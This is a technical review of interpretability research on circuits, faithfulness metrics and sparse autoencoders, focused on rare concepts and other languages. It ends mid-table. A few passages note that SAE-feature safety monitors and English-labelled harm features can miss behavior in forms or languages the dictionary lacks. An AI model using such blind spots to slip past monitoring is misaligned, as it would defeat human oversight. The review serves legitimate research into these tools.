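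Studies of individual neurons point to more specialization. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, reported a group of neurons with an unusually strong influence on how models predict rare tokens. *Distributed Specialization* (2025), by the same team, describes the method in more detail. They replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average in the last MLP of several GPT-2 and Pythia models, and measured how much the prediction error changed. For rare tokens, about 1% of the neurons had much more influence than the trend among the others would predict, but no such group stood out for common tokens.

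Liu (2025) found in *No Clustering, No Routing* that rare-token neurons tended to activate together but did not form a separate module. Rare tokens reached these neurons through the same attention heads as common tokens. Liu describes them as supplementing the neurons that suffice for common tokens.

This is consistent with the circuit results. ACDC treated each MLP as a single node, so two circuits could contain the same MLP while relying on different neurons inside it. The rare-token neurons were also in the last MLP, just before the output, where they may adjust the probability of rare tokens without helping to find the word to copy. Testing these neurons on the copying task would help show whether they contribute to it.

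### How rare the words were

None of these experiments tested very rare words. The training text for Pythia has about 300 billion tokens, so even words in the rarest of the four matched bands appeared at least 390,000 times. Bayat Makou and colleagues had defined a fifth, rarer band, but only 97 of its words were lowercase, too few to match for length. Words in that band still appeared more than 110,000 times each, compared with a hundred times for the village schoolteacher's name.

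They analyzed the fifth band separately, without matching for length. In Pythia-1.4B, when circuits from the other bands were tested on the fifth band's words, they kept an average of 85% of the accuracy of the fifth band's own circuits, and the worst kept only 61%. The fifth band's circuits kept an average of 93% when tested on the other bands' words. Liu and colleagues likewise left out the very rarest tokens, because their behavior was erratic and inconsistent across analyses.

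The use of single-token words also matters because models usually process rare names as several tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts, such as a word's meaning during translation. In Llama 2 7B, the two kinds were harder to tell apart for single-token words than for words of two or three tokens. Copying a name like "Hallsteinsson" may therefore depend on separate roles for these heads that are harder to see in tests with single-token words.

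Findings about copying may not extend to factual recall, mainly because copying needs no stored knowledge. It can even help a model in contexts it has rarely seen. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) examined tokens that models predicted well even though they had rarely seen similar contexts in training. In 61% of these cases, the model could have found the answer by repeating a pair of tokens from earlier in the same text, compared with 11.2% of cases elsewhere. By contrast, a model can recall a person's birthplace only if it has learned it. A similar experiment on recall could use planted facts about invented people and extract circuits only for the facts the model has learned.

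## Clean templates and messy text

The copying experiments varied the words and kept the sentence pattern fixed. Other researchers have put common words into changed sentences. The circuit for the Mary-and-John prompts kept its parts when the sentences changed, but the simple algorithm its discoverers described did not hold up, and the circuit gave the wrong name on some ordinary prompts. A circuit for matching verbs to their subjects worked better on new sentences.

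### Three steps to "Mary"

For prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small's circuit implements a three-step algorithm:

1. Find every name so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

Duplicate-token attention heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name is a repeat. Inhibition heads bring that signal to the end of the prompt, where it steers the name-mover heads away from "John". The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

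The copying step has good support. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name-mover head attending fully to one name, that name was among the head's five strongest outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The whole circuit has 26 heads, each included only at certain tokens. To run it alone, Wang and colleagues replaced all other head activations with averages from prompts containing three unrelated names, none repeated.

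### When a circuit beats its model

If GPT-2 small removes every repeated name, it should fail when Mary's name also appears twice. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested this by adding "Mary was happy" before John gives her the drink. In another version, they also added "Mary sat on a bench". They generated 200 prompts of each type and measured the difference between the two names' logits, which is positive when the model prefers the right name.

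| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The model became less confident but did not fail. With two Marys, the right name was still about eight times as likely as the wrong one. The original circuit outperformed the model it was supposed to explain. Its faithfulness was 1.29 with two Marys and 2.59 with three, where 1 would be a perfect match.

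The circuit's success was an artifact of the test. In the original circuit, the duplicate-token heads receive information only from the second "John", so running the circuit alone replaces their information from the second "Mary" with an average. The heads can then mark only "John" as a repeat, which steers the circuit to the correct answer. In the full model, one inhibition head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice as much.

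Nainani and colleagues then searched for the connections that the full model uses on the new prompts. They found the same 26 heads and 110 edges, plus ten edges for each extra "Mary". This extended circuit (last column) reproduced 77% to 79% of the model's logit difference. The new edges let the heads mark "Mary" as a repeat too, so the circuit is less accurate but behaves more like the model.

This looks like one mechanism with more inputs, since the search covered every head in the model and found no new name movers. But the three-step description can't be complete, because removing both repeated names would leave no name to output. Two other inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why the model still prefers "Mary". The model also does better when "Mary" comes first, and one early head attends mainly to whichever name comes first.

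### How an average can hide wrong answers

Faithfulness scores like these divide the circuit's average logit difference by the model's. Suppose that the model favors the right name by 3 on each of 100 prompts, while the circuit scores 3.5 on 90 of them and −1.5 on the other ten. The circuit's average is

(90 × 3.5 − 10 × 1.5) / 100 = 3,

so its faithfulness is exactly 1, even though it prefers the wrong name on one prompt in ten. Calculating a ratio for each prompt and averaging the 100 ratios also gives 1.

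To find such cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the largest errors of three published circuits. They ran each circuit on clean prompts, corrupted the signals from the rest of the model, and measured the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. If the full model is certain of a word, a divergence of 7 means the circuit gives that word a probability of about one in 1,000.

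The main test paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, making a million pairs. For the Mary-and-John circuit, the average divergence was 5.15 and the worst was 14.64. This test is harsh because the two prompts in a pair could differ in place and object as well as names. The researchers defend it by arguing that the algorithm shouldn't depend on places or objects. A fairer test used a million pairs in which the two prompts differed only in names. The average divergence was then 0.59 and 99% of pairs were below 2.49, but the worst still reached 8.83.

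The sentences on which the circuit does badly are ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob "had a lot of fun at the house" and Jacob gave a necklace to someone. GPT-2 small correctly predicted "Stephen" as the next word, but the circuit predicted "Jacob", which it rated nearly 700 times as likely as any other word. In all ten of the worst matched pairs that the study lists, the circuit predicted the giver's name.

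Seven of these ten prompts involve a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The wording is an equally plausible cause, since all ten prompts say that the pair "had a lot of fun". The corrupted prompts probably contributed too. The prompt about Stephen and Jacob was paired with a corrupted prompt about Jacob and Kelly, so activations from outside the circuit could have carried "Jacob" in the position where "Stephen" belonged. Three of the five worst pairs have this problem, but most of the ten share no names.

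The errors suggest that the circuit leaves something out, but they don't show whether the missing part belongs to a separate mechanism. A researcher could find one circuit on prompts about kisses and another on prompts about drinks, then run each on the other's prompts. If the kiss circuit worked on both, the original circuit probably lacked some connections. If each worked only on its own prompts, separate mechanisms would be more likely.

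The same study found milder worst cases in a circuit for prompts such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where the model should continue with a number above 94. On matched pairs, the circuit's divergence averaged 0.08 and peaked at 0.60. Even in the ten worst cases, its first choice was a valid year. A circuit for completing Python documentation had a maximum divergence of 9.97.

Finding rare failures takes many prompts. By the study's formula, about 1,050 independent prompts are enough to estimate, with 95% confidence, an upper limit on error that holds for at least 99% of prompts. Raising both figures to 99.9% takes about 31,000 prompts. These guarantees cover only prompts like those in the sample, which had eight possible objects.

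A terrible score on one prompt can also be misleading. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) measures how far each prompt's faithfulness is from 1. For one prompt about verb agreement, the distance was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges and about 80 for a larger one. The paper finds that extreme scores usually come from dividing by a number close to zero, as with normalized effects in causal tracing. If switching from the corrupted to the clean prompt changes the model's preference by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.11, faithfulness is 0.11/0.01 = 11, although the two changes differ by only 0.10.

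This is more likely on prompts where the model has low confidence, as is often the case with rare words. Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the circuit's total effect by the model's total effect, which gives less weight to such prompts. But the 100-prompt example shows that errors can still cancel out. Reporting how often the circuit and the model differ on which answer scores higher, along with the largest gaps before division, would solve both problems.

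### Name order and wording

Averaging can also combine prompts that a model handles differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by tracing a separate circuit for each Mary-and-John prompt that a model answered correctly. The prompts had 15 wordings and two name orders, with the correct name either first ("Mary and John") or second ("John and Mary").

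For each attention head in a circuit, they identified the signals that made it attend to a particular token. A signal is what one earlier component contributes along one direction that the head is sensitive to. They grouped the prompts by how many edges and signals their circuits shared. In GPT-2 small, the prompts formed two groups that matched the name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the prompts formed many smaller groups that matched the wording.

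The copying experiments showed that overlap between circuits is weak evidence about mechanisms, but Franco and colleagues also compared the signals that the shared heads received. In GPT-2 small, many of these signals were similar for both name orders, but one important name-mover head received inputs that pointed in partly opposite directions for the two orders. When the right name came second, four earlier heads in a typical circuit marked it as the "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name came first, the name mover relied on more general cues about sentence structure.

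This is better evidence for different mechanisms than a low overlap would be, since the same head appears in both circuits but responds to different information. It is still not conclusive, because the comparison used one representative circuit for each name order and a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals. For 63% of the GPT-2 signals that Franco and colleagues sampled, the description fit the signal's strongest examples significantly better than it fit random text.

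A stronger test would be to take the name mover's input signal from a "John and Mary" prompt and insert it into a "Mary and John" prompt. If the signal means "choose the second item", the model should wrongly answer "John". If it still answers "Mary", the signals from the two prompts have the same effect even though they look different.

### Agreement circuits with little in common

Wu and colleagues found an even sharper division in subject-verb agreement. They identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts based on 15 sentence patterns. The patterns fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common, although circuits within each group shared many. Random variation between searches can't explain this difference, because it would also have reduced the overlap within each group.

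Wu and colleagues conclude that different templates activate different circuits, and that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task because there are endless templates. Training models to use fewer weights did not clearly help. It increased the overlap between templates, but on one of two coding tasks, it increased the overlap between unrelated tasks about as much.

The position of the subject could explain the division. In six of the 15 patterns, the noun that determines the verb is the last word of the prompt, as in "The teachers the parent", where the next verb belongs to "parent". In the other nine, it comes earlier, so the model has to carry the information across several words. If this is what separates the two groups, the near-zero overlap reflects a difference in what the model has to do, and a rewording that keeps the subject in the same position might not change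 the circuit much.

The study includes one example of transfer between two prompts, in which Wu and colleagues ran "The teachers the parent" with a circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and". They scored each run by the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones. The full model scored 0.120, the prompt's own circuit 0.072 and the other prompt's circuit −0.224. Transfer in the opposite direction mostly worked, with the full model scoring 0.353, the prompt's own circuit 0.336 and the other prompt's circuit 0.257.

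Wu and colleagues take the negative score to mean that the borrowed circuit pushes the model toward the wrong verb. But even an empty circuit should score below zero, because every activation would come from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form. Without a score for the corrupted prompt alone, the comparison can't rule out that the circuit had little effect.

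### An agreement circuit that transfers

More extensive transfer tests gave better results. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found an agreement circuit in Pythia-1B with only 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons process whether the subject is singular or plural, the head carries this information to the end of the prompt, and the other eight neurons adjust the verb.

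They found the circuit with sentences such as "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is". To test it, they ran the full model on such a sentence but replaced the circuit's activations with those from the matching plural sentence, "The keys to the cabinet". If the circuit controls agreement, the model should now prefer "are". They measured

sufficiency = (*G*_original − *G*_swapped) / (*G*_original − *G*_other),

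where *G* is the average log probability of the original sentence's verb minus that of the other sentence's verb. The three values come from the original sentence, the same sentence with swapped activations, and the other sentence. At 100%, swapping the circuit's activations has the same effect as changing the subject itself.

| Change | Example | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | The guard near the doctors | 83% |
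| Clause about the subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 89% |
| Clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 80% |
| Nothing after the subject | The guard | 78% |
| Wikipedia sentences | The origins of Imagism | 82% |
| 13 new subjects | lawyer, nurse | 82% |
| 36 new verbs | runs/run | 85% |
| Opening phrase | At the office, the guard near the doctors | 85% |
| Longer description | The guard near the respected senior doctors | 88% |
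| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | 42% |

The new verbs are less common, so the result for them is especially relevant to rare words. The model's preference for the right form was weaker for these verbs, with a gap of 2.19 compared with 3.48, but the circuit controlled about the same share of that preference. A weaker preference therefore doesn't have to mean a different mechanism.

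The adverb is the clear exception. Pythia-1B still strongly preferred the right verb after "often", so it could still match verb and subject. But swapping the circuit's activations only reduced the preference from 3.70 to 0.56, without reversing it. Yao and colleagues suggest that the last eight neurons work only after a noun, in which case other neurons would replace them after an adverb and the rest of the mechanism would stay the same. To check this, they propose keeping the earlier part of the circuit and searching for new neurons at the adverb. If the earlier part also had little effect there, the model would probably be using a different mechanism.

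Yao and colleagues also moved activations between sentence patterns. Activations from the longer patterns had a sufficiency of 85% to 93% in "The guard", but activations from "The guard" had a sufficiency of only 53% to 59% in the longer patterns. This is consistent with the subject's position mattering, because the subject is the last word in "The guard" and the model doesn't need to carry information about it forward. It may also help reconcile the two studies, since most of Yao and colleagues' tests separated the subject from the verb.

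### Misspellings and everyday text

Of the text used in these tests, the Wikipedia sentences are the closest to ordinary writing, but Yao and colleagues still cleaned them up. They chose 80 sentences, changed past-tense verbs to the present and wrote a singular or plural counterpart for each. Every subject and verb had to be a single token. None of the experiments used misspellings, slang, long conversations or real messages from users.

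Misspellings would be a hard test for the Mary-and-John circuit because its duplicate-token heads detect repeated names. Suppose a prompt introduces "John" but later misspells his name as "jonh" when he gives someone a drink. A person would recognize the typo, but the two spellings have different tokens. If GPT-2 small still predicts "Mary", it must either connect the two spellings or find the answer without detecting a repeat.

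A researcher could patch activations at "jonh" to see whether the same heads matter, and compare the results with prompts in which a third person, such as Alice, gives the drink. If the heads respond to "jonh" as they do to "John", the original explanation extends to misspelled names. If they respond as they do to "Alice" and the model still reliably prefers "Mary", another mechanism must be producing the answer. If the model no longer prefers "Mary", it has probably failed to recognize the name, and it gives no correct answer for the circuit to explain.

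The usual way of isolating a circuit would need changes for this experiment. Wang and colleagues' averages require tokens to line up across prompts, but a misspelled name may split into several tokens, as rare names often do. Franco and colleagues' method traces one prompt at a time and doesn't need a corrupted version of it, so it could handle misspelled names, and perhaps real messages too.

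## Sparse autoencoders and rare concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of features from a model's activations on ordinary text. Unlike a circuit study, it doesn't require a researcher to choose a task and write prompts for it, so it could reveal concepts that nobody thought to test. But whether a concept gets its own feature depends heavily on how often the concept appears in the SAE's training text.

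### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of numbers, one per feature, most of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly feature *i* is active, *d*ᵢ is a vector of length 1 that gives the feature's direction, and *b* is a constant vector. Training minimizes the average, over many tokens, of

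‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activity, which keeps most features at zero for any given token, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. The objective has no term for concepts, so researchers label the features afterwards by looking at the text that activates them.

Because the objective is an average over tokens, a feature's contribution is how much it reduces the loss each time it is active, multiplied by how often it is active. Suppose that one concept appears once per thousand tokens, another appears once per ten million, and the SAE has one unused feature. That feature could represent the rare concept, which has no feature yet, or it could help split the common concept into two finer ones. Even if the split reduces the loss only 1% as much per occurrence, it reduces the average loss 100 times more, because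 the common concept appears 10,000 times as often.

Rare concepts are also slower to learn. The gradient of the rebuilding error with respect to a feature's direction is

−2 *f*ᵢ(*x*) (*x* − *x̂*),

which is zero on every token where the feature is inactive. If the feature is active with probability *ρ*, its average update is therefore *ρ* times its average update on the tokens that activate it. In a billion training tokens, the common concept appears a million times and the rare one 100 times. With batches of 4,096 tokens, the common concept appears about four times in each batch, and the rare one appears in roughly one batch out of 2,400.

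Most SAEs are trained with Adam, an optimizer that reduces this disadvantage by rescaling updates. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) analyze a simplified case in which the correct feature activations are already known. Even in this case, learning speeds under Adam differ by a factor of at least the square root of the frequency ratio. For these two concepts, that factor is at least 100, instead of 10,000.

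### Frequency and dictionary size in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known evidence from a large language model comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. Many features in the larger SAEs were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features |
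|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

To find out which concepts had a feature, the researchers gave Claude a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active features at the last token. Claude described what activated each one, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept. They tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables.

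Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not. In all four categories, a concept had an even chance of getting a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that frequency was a little less than one mention per 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once per billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

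Claude could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many areas of the city, but the researchers found features in the dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary split into eleven finer features in the largest. This is what you would expect if splitting a common concept often reduces the average loss more than adding a rare one.

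Two measurement problems make the threshold less certain. The researchers measured frequency by searching for single words in text similar to the SAEs' training data, so the count for "lead" the metal also included "lead" the verb. The test for dead features also uses too small a sample for the rarest concepts. If mentions are independent, a concept that appears once per 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of being absent from a sample of 10 million, so a working feature for it could be counted as dead.

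The analysis also can't separate the effect of the SAEs' training data from the effect of Claude's. The SAEs learned from a mixture of text very similar to Claude's training data, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other. Claude might represent rare elements too weakly for any SAE to find.

### Synthetic features with known frequencies

Synthetic data removes this ambiguity. A researcher invents a set of feature directions, decides how often each is active, and adds the active ones together to make artificial activations. Every feature is known to be present, so if the SAE misses one, the method has failed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When the features differed in frequency, every type of SAE tested recovered only the most frequent ones.

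Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger benchmark whose features also overlap, occur together and form hierarchies. They present it as a minimum standard, because an SAE that fails on data made entirely of linear features is unlikely to succeed on a real model. Vafaii and colleagues used a version with 16,384 features and gave each SAE the same number of dictionary entries, so lack of space couldn't explain a failure.

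They used F1 to score how well each SAE detected the features. F1 penalizes both misses and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. The last column shows the results after they changed the training procedure, mainly to keep features from dying.

| Method | All features | Rarest quarter | Rarest quarter, changed recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
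| Matryoshka | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Standard (as described above) | 0.64 | 0.52 | – |
| Matching pursuit | 0.78 | 0.82 | – |
| BeFOND | 0.97 | 0.95 | – |

The first three methods are widely used variants that limit activity in other ways, and all of them did worse on rare features even when the dictionary had room for each one. In the JumpReLU SAEs, about half the dictionary was dead. But the changed training recipes recovered much of the loss, so a good part of the problem comes from how people train SAEs rather than from the idea itself.

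Matching pursuit did slightly better on rare features than overall. It picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, which helps separate overlapping features. This suggests that some of the apparent effect of frequency comes from confusion between similar directions, and that this confusion affects rare features most.

However, these "rare" features were much more common than the rare concept in the billion-token example, which appeared 100 times. Even the least frequent feature was active about once per 2,000 samples, or roughly 100,000 times during training.

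### Compensating for rarity

BeFOND, in the last row of the table, is Vafaii and colleagues' own method, and it changes both halves of the problem. It decides which features are active over several rounds, in which overlapping features compete to explain the same activation. It updates the dictionary with a natural gradient, which in the simplest case divides each feature's update by how often the feature is active, so the factor *ρ* cancels.

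The researchers prove that this rule learns rare and common features at the same rate, provided that the inferred activations stay fixed during the update and the model's expected activity matches its inferred activity. In a supporting experiment, BeFOND reached an F1 of 0.28 on rare features after 1,000 updates, while a version with the same inference method but ordinary gradient learning was still below that after 100,000. The two versions' settings were tuned separately, so the comparison isn't exact.

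Equal learning rates don't add examples of a rare concept. If the dataset has only 100 noisy examples of it, the autoencoder still has to learn the concept from those 100, and batches without the concept still contain no information about it.

The tests on a real language model provide little evidence about rare concepts. Vafaii and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and measured how well the single best feature could identify each of 113 properties of text. With 524,288 features, BeFOND's accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 77.4% for the best of the standard methods. Its lead was larger, 0.827 to 0.748, on a test of whether editing features changes one attribute of an entity without changing the others. Vafaii and colleagues did not break down either result by concept frequency. They also trained on only 50 million tokens, so a concept that appears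 once per ten million tokens would occur about five times.

BeFOND's main cost is time. The current version takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK on the same data.

A method's results also depend on whether its assumptions about frequency fit the data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes another method that aims for a chosen range of activation frequencies. Nobody knows the right range for a language model in advance, but in a synthetic test with 128 features, the method recovered all of them when the range was right and 3.9% when it was wrong.

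### Larger dictionaries

Making the dictionary larger is the most direct remedy, and it did bring in rarer concepts in Claude. But Templeton and colleagues note that training compute grows with the number of features multiplied by the amount of data, and that the data probably has to grow in proportion to the features, because each feature needs a certain number of examples. Ten times as many features would then take 100 times as much compute. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much, even if the share of dead features stayed the same.

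A larger dictionary also doesn't use all its new features for missing concepts. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the standard objective keeps rewarding finer distinctions as the dictionary grows. In the extreme case, the best solution gives every separate direction in the data its own feature. Splitting therefore doesn't stop once the SAE has one feature per concept.

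Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found another drawback of larger dictionaries, this time in image models. They matched features to human-annotated attributes in bird photographs, then edited single attributes, for example changing a solid breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. For one common type of SAE, the match with the annotations improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The largest dictionary tested had only 4,096 features, so the result is more a warning about how to judge large dictionaries than evidence about language models.

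### Specialized training text

A remedy that takes less compute is to make the rare concept more common in the training text. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, started with a sample of about 9,200 tokens from physics papers and an SAE trained on general web text. They searched the web text for passages similar to the sample, collected 13.9 million tokens, and continued training the SAE on them.

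In the earlier example, suppose a search of the billion tokens collects 14 million that include 90 of the 100 mentions. The concept's frequency rises from one in ten million to about one in 156,000. This helps with both dictionary space and learning speed, but the SAE still has only 90 mentions to learn from.

The specialized SAE had features for a clearly larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers than an SAE trained further on general text. A token counted as having a feature if it was among the ten tokens that a feature most strongly promoted as the model's next token. This test is rough because a feature can promote a word without representing the concept behind it.

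Muhamed and colleagues also tried a "tilted" objective, which replaces the average loss over a batch of *N* examples with

(1/*t*) log[(1/*N*) Σ exp(*t* *L*ⱼ)],

where *L*ⱼ is the loss on example *j*. When *t* is large, the worst-explained examples dominate, and these often contain rare concepts. In a tiny SAE for children's stories, this reduced the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. The resulting features were broader, which suits detection better than precise editing.

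Their most striking result comes from a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The researchers removed features related to gender, then tested the classifier on both sexes in both jobs. For the group with the lowest accuracy, it scored 76.0% with the general SAEs and 88.5% with the specialized ones. Retraining the classifier raised these figures to 89.0% and 89.5%, which eliminated most of the advantage. Gender is also a common concept in biographies, and the general SAEs didn't get the extra training that the specialized ones did. The result shows that specialization can help with a task, but it doesn't show that specialization recovers rare concepts.

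*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that a reasonably sized SAE trained on medical text can learn all the features the field requires. Its evidence is that its SAEs leave little of the variation in the activations unexplained. But a disease that appears once per ten million tokens contributes almost nothing to the total variation, so an SAE could miss it entirely and still score well.

The main limitation of specialization is that you have to know what you are looking for. A poor starting sample leads to the wrong passages. Repeated training on the sample itself also made the physics SAE worse on physics text in a different format.

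### When the text changes

People will eventually run a specialized SAE on text outside its specialty, and a general one on text that was scarce in its training data. Dorrell's theory offers a way to detect when a dictionary no longer suits the text.

An optimal dictionary can't contain a feature that is active only when another feature is active. If "dog" and "labrador" have separate, perpendicular features, both are active at strength 1 on the word "labrador", so the penalty is 2*λ*. If the "labrador" feature instead pointed halfway between the two directions, it could produce the same rebuilt activation alone at strength √2, with a penalty of only 1.41*λ*. Training therefore tends to produce a "labrador" feature that includes the "dog" direction and a "dog" feature that is inactive for labradors.

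Dorrell turns this into a condition that any pair of features in an optimal dictionary must meet, and tests it on an SAE trained on web text for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. None of the 14 million feature pairs he could test violated the condition on the training text or on English Wikipedia. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. They also became more common as he applied the SAE to layers further from layer 8.

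One feature responds to French loan words, which are rare in English text. On French Wikipedia, it is so widespread that it is active everywhere that a feature for words like "as" is active. Another feature responds to islands and beaches in web text but to nested indentation in code, so someone who relied on its original label would wrongly conclude that the code was about islands and beaches. Labels can also fail in subtler ways when the language changes.

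The check is easy to run because it needs no labels, but a dictionary that passes isn't necessarily complete or even optimal. The check also covered only the about 3,700 features that were active often enough to measure, which leaves out the rare ones. A violation shows that the SAE would have learned a different dictionary from the new text, but not how much information the existing one loses.

### What a missing feature shows

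Suppose nobody can find a feature for some London boroughs, including Havering. Claude may lack the concept of Havering, or the dictionary may have missed it. Claude can name all the boroughs, so here the dictionary missed it. For most concepts, a researcher needs more evidence to tell which explanation is right.

Even a complete search of the dictionary can't rule out a third possibility, that several features represent the concept together. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together be enough to identify New York City. Absorption, as in the labrador example, has a similar effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent.

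Probes can help separate these possibilities. The researcher writes a few hundred passages that describe Havering through places such as Romford and Upminster, and as many about other boroughs. None of the passages names its borough, so the probes can't rely on the name. The researcher trains one probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions, then tests both on new passages that mention different places.

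| Original activations | Rebuilt activations | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe works | Probe works | Several features represent the concept together |
| Probe works | Probe fails | The dictionary missed the concept |
| Probe fails | Probe fails | The model lacks the concept, or represents it elsewhere or nonlinearly |

Writing the passages avoids the shortage of natural examples, which is the SAE's main difficulty. The comparison seems worthwhile because, in Klotz and colleagues' tests, probes on the original image data identified bird attributes much better than the best-matching groups of SAE features did.

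The second row of the table also needs a causal check, since the model may not use what the probe detects. The researcher replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and asks which borough Romford is in. If the model now fails, the researcher adds back what the SAE left out, *x* − *x̂*, but only along the probe's direction. If this restores the right answer and adding an equally large vector in a random direction doesn't, the model was using information that the SAE had left out of its reconstruction.

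Training a specialized SAE on the Havering passages is another option, but finding a new feature wouldn't by itself show that the model has learned anything about Havering. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that SAEs trained on models with randomized weights have sometimes scored about as well on interpretability as those trained on real models. A feature can therefore reflect patterns in the text that the model hasn't learned. The new feature would count as evidence only if suppressing it changed the model's answers about Havering more than its answers about other boroughs.

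Showing that a model lacks a concept is harder. The model should fail questions in several wordings and fail to complete passages that lead up to the answer, and probes should fail at several layers. The researcher should also run the same procedure, with the same number of examples, on an equally obscure concept that the model is known to have. If the probe fails there too, its failure on the first concept is not evidence that the concept is missing. Safety monitors that watch for particular SAE features need the same kind of control, because those features can be inactive both when the behavior is absent and when the dictionary has no feature for that form of it.

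## Evidence from other languages and scripts

An SAE can have a feature for a concept and still miss that concept in another language. Translation is a useful test of interpretability tools because it can make a text much rarer while keeping most of its meaning. Results so far suggest that models share much of their processing across languages. But features and harm detectors found in English tend to be less reliable in languages with little training text.

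### How features get their labels

A dictionary can contain millions of features, so a language model usually writes the labels. It reads the passages on which a feature was most active and describes what they have in common. To grade the label, a second model uses it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical accuracy of 70% to 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

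A feature's strongest activating examples tend to come from the most common kinds of text. Suppose a feature responds equally strongly to deception in English and Serbian, and a labeling model is given its top 20 examples. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large web archive, and Serbian of 0.20% to 0.27%, or roughly one Serbian page for every 180 English ones. If the examples came from those pages, the chance that at least one was Serbian would be only about 10%. The label would probably be "deception" whether or not the feature responded to deception in Serbian, and testing the label on more text from the same mixture would hardly help. Lamsiyah and colleagues classify a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence.

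Labels can omit the language even when it is the most distinctive thing about a feature. Andrylie and colleagues looked for features that are active mainly in one language. Their published labels for two English features describe conversational phrases and the structure of formal writing, and neither mentions English.

### One language in two scripts

Serbian speakers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a program can convert text from one to the other exactly. "Beograd" and "Београд" are the same word. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses this to change the script while keeping the language, wording and meaning fixed.

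The experiment used 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. Claude paraphrased each sentence, and native speakers corrected 4% of the English paraphrases, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian. Karne also paired every sentence with an unrelated one of similar length. The full set had 3,600 texts, counting the English, Russian and two Serbian versions (one in each script).

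Karne ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token. The overlap between two texts is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in either.

| What differs between the texts | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian Cyrillic and Latin) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English and its paraphrase) | 0.63 |
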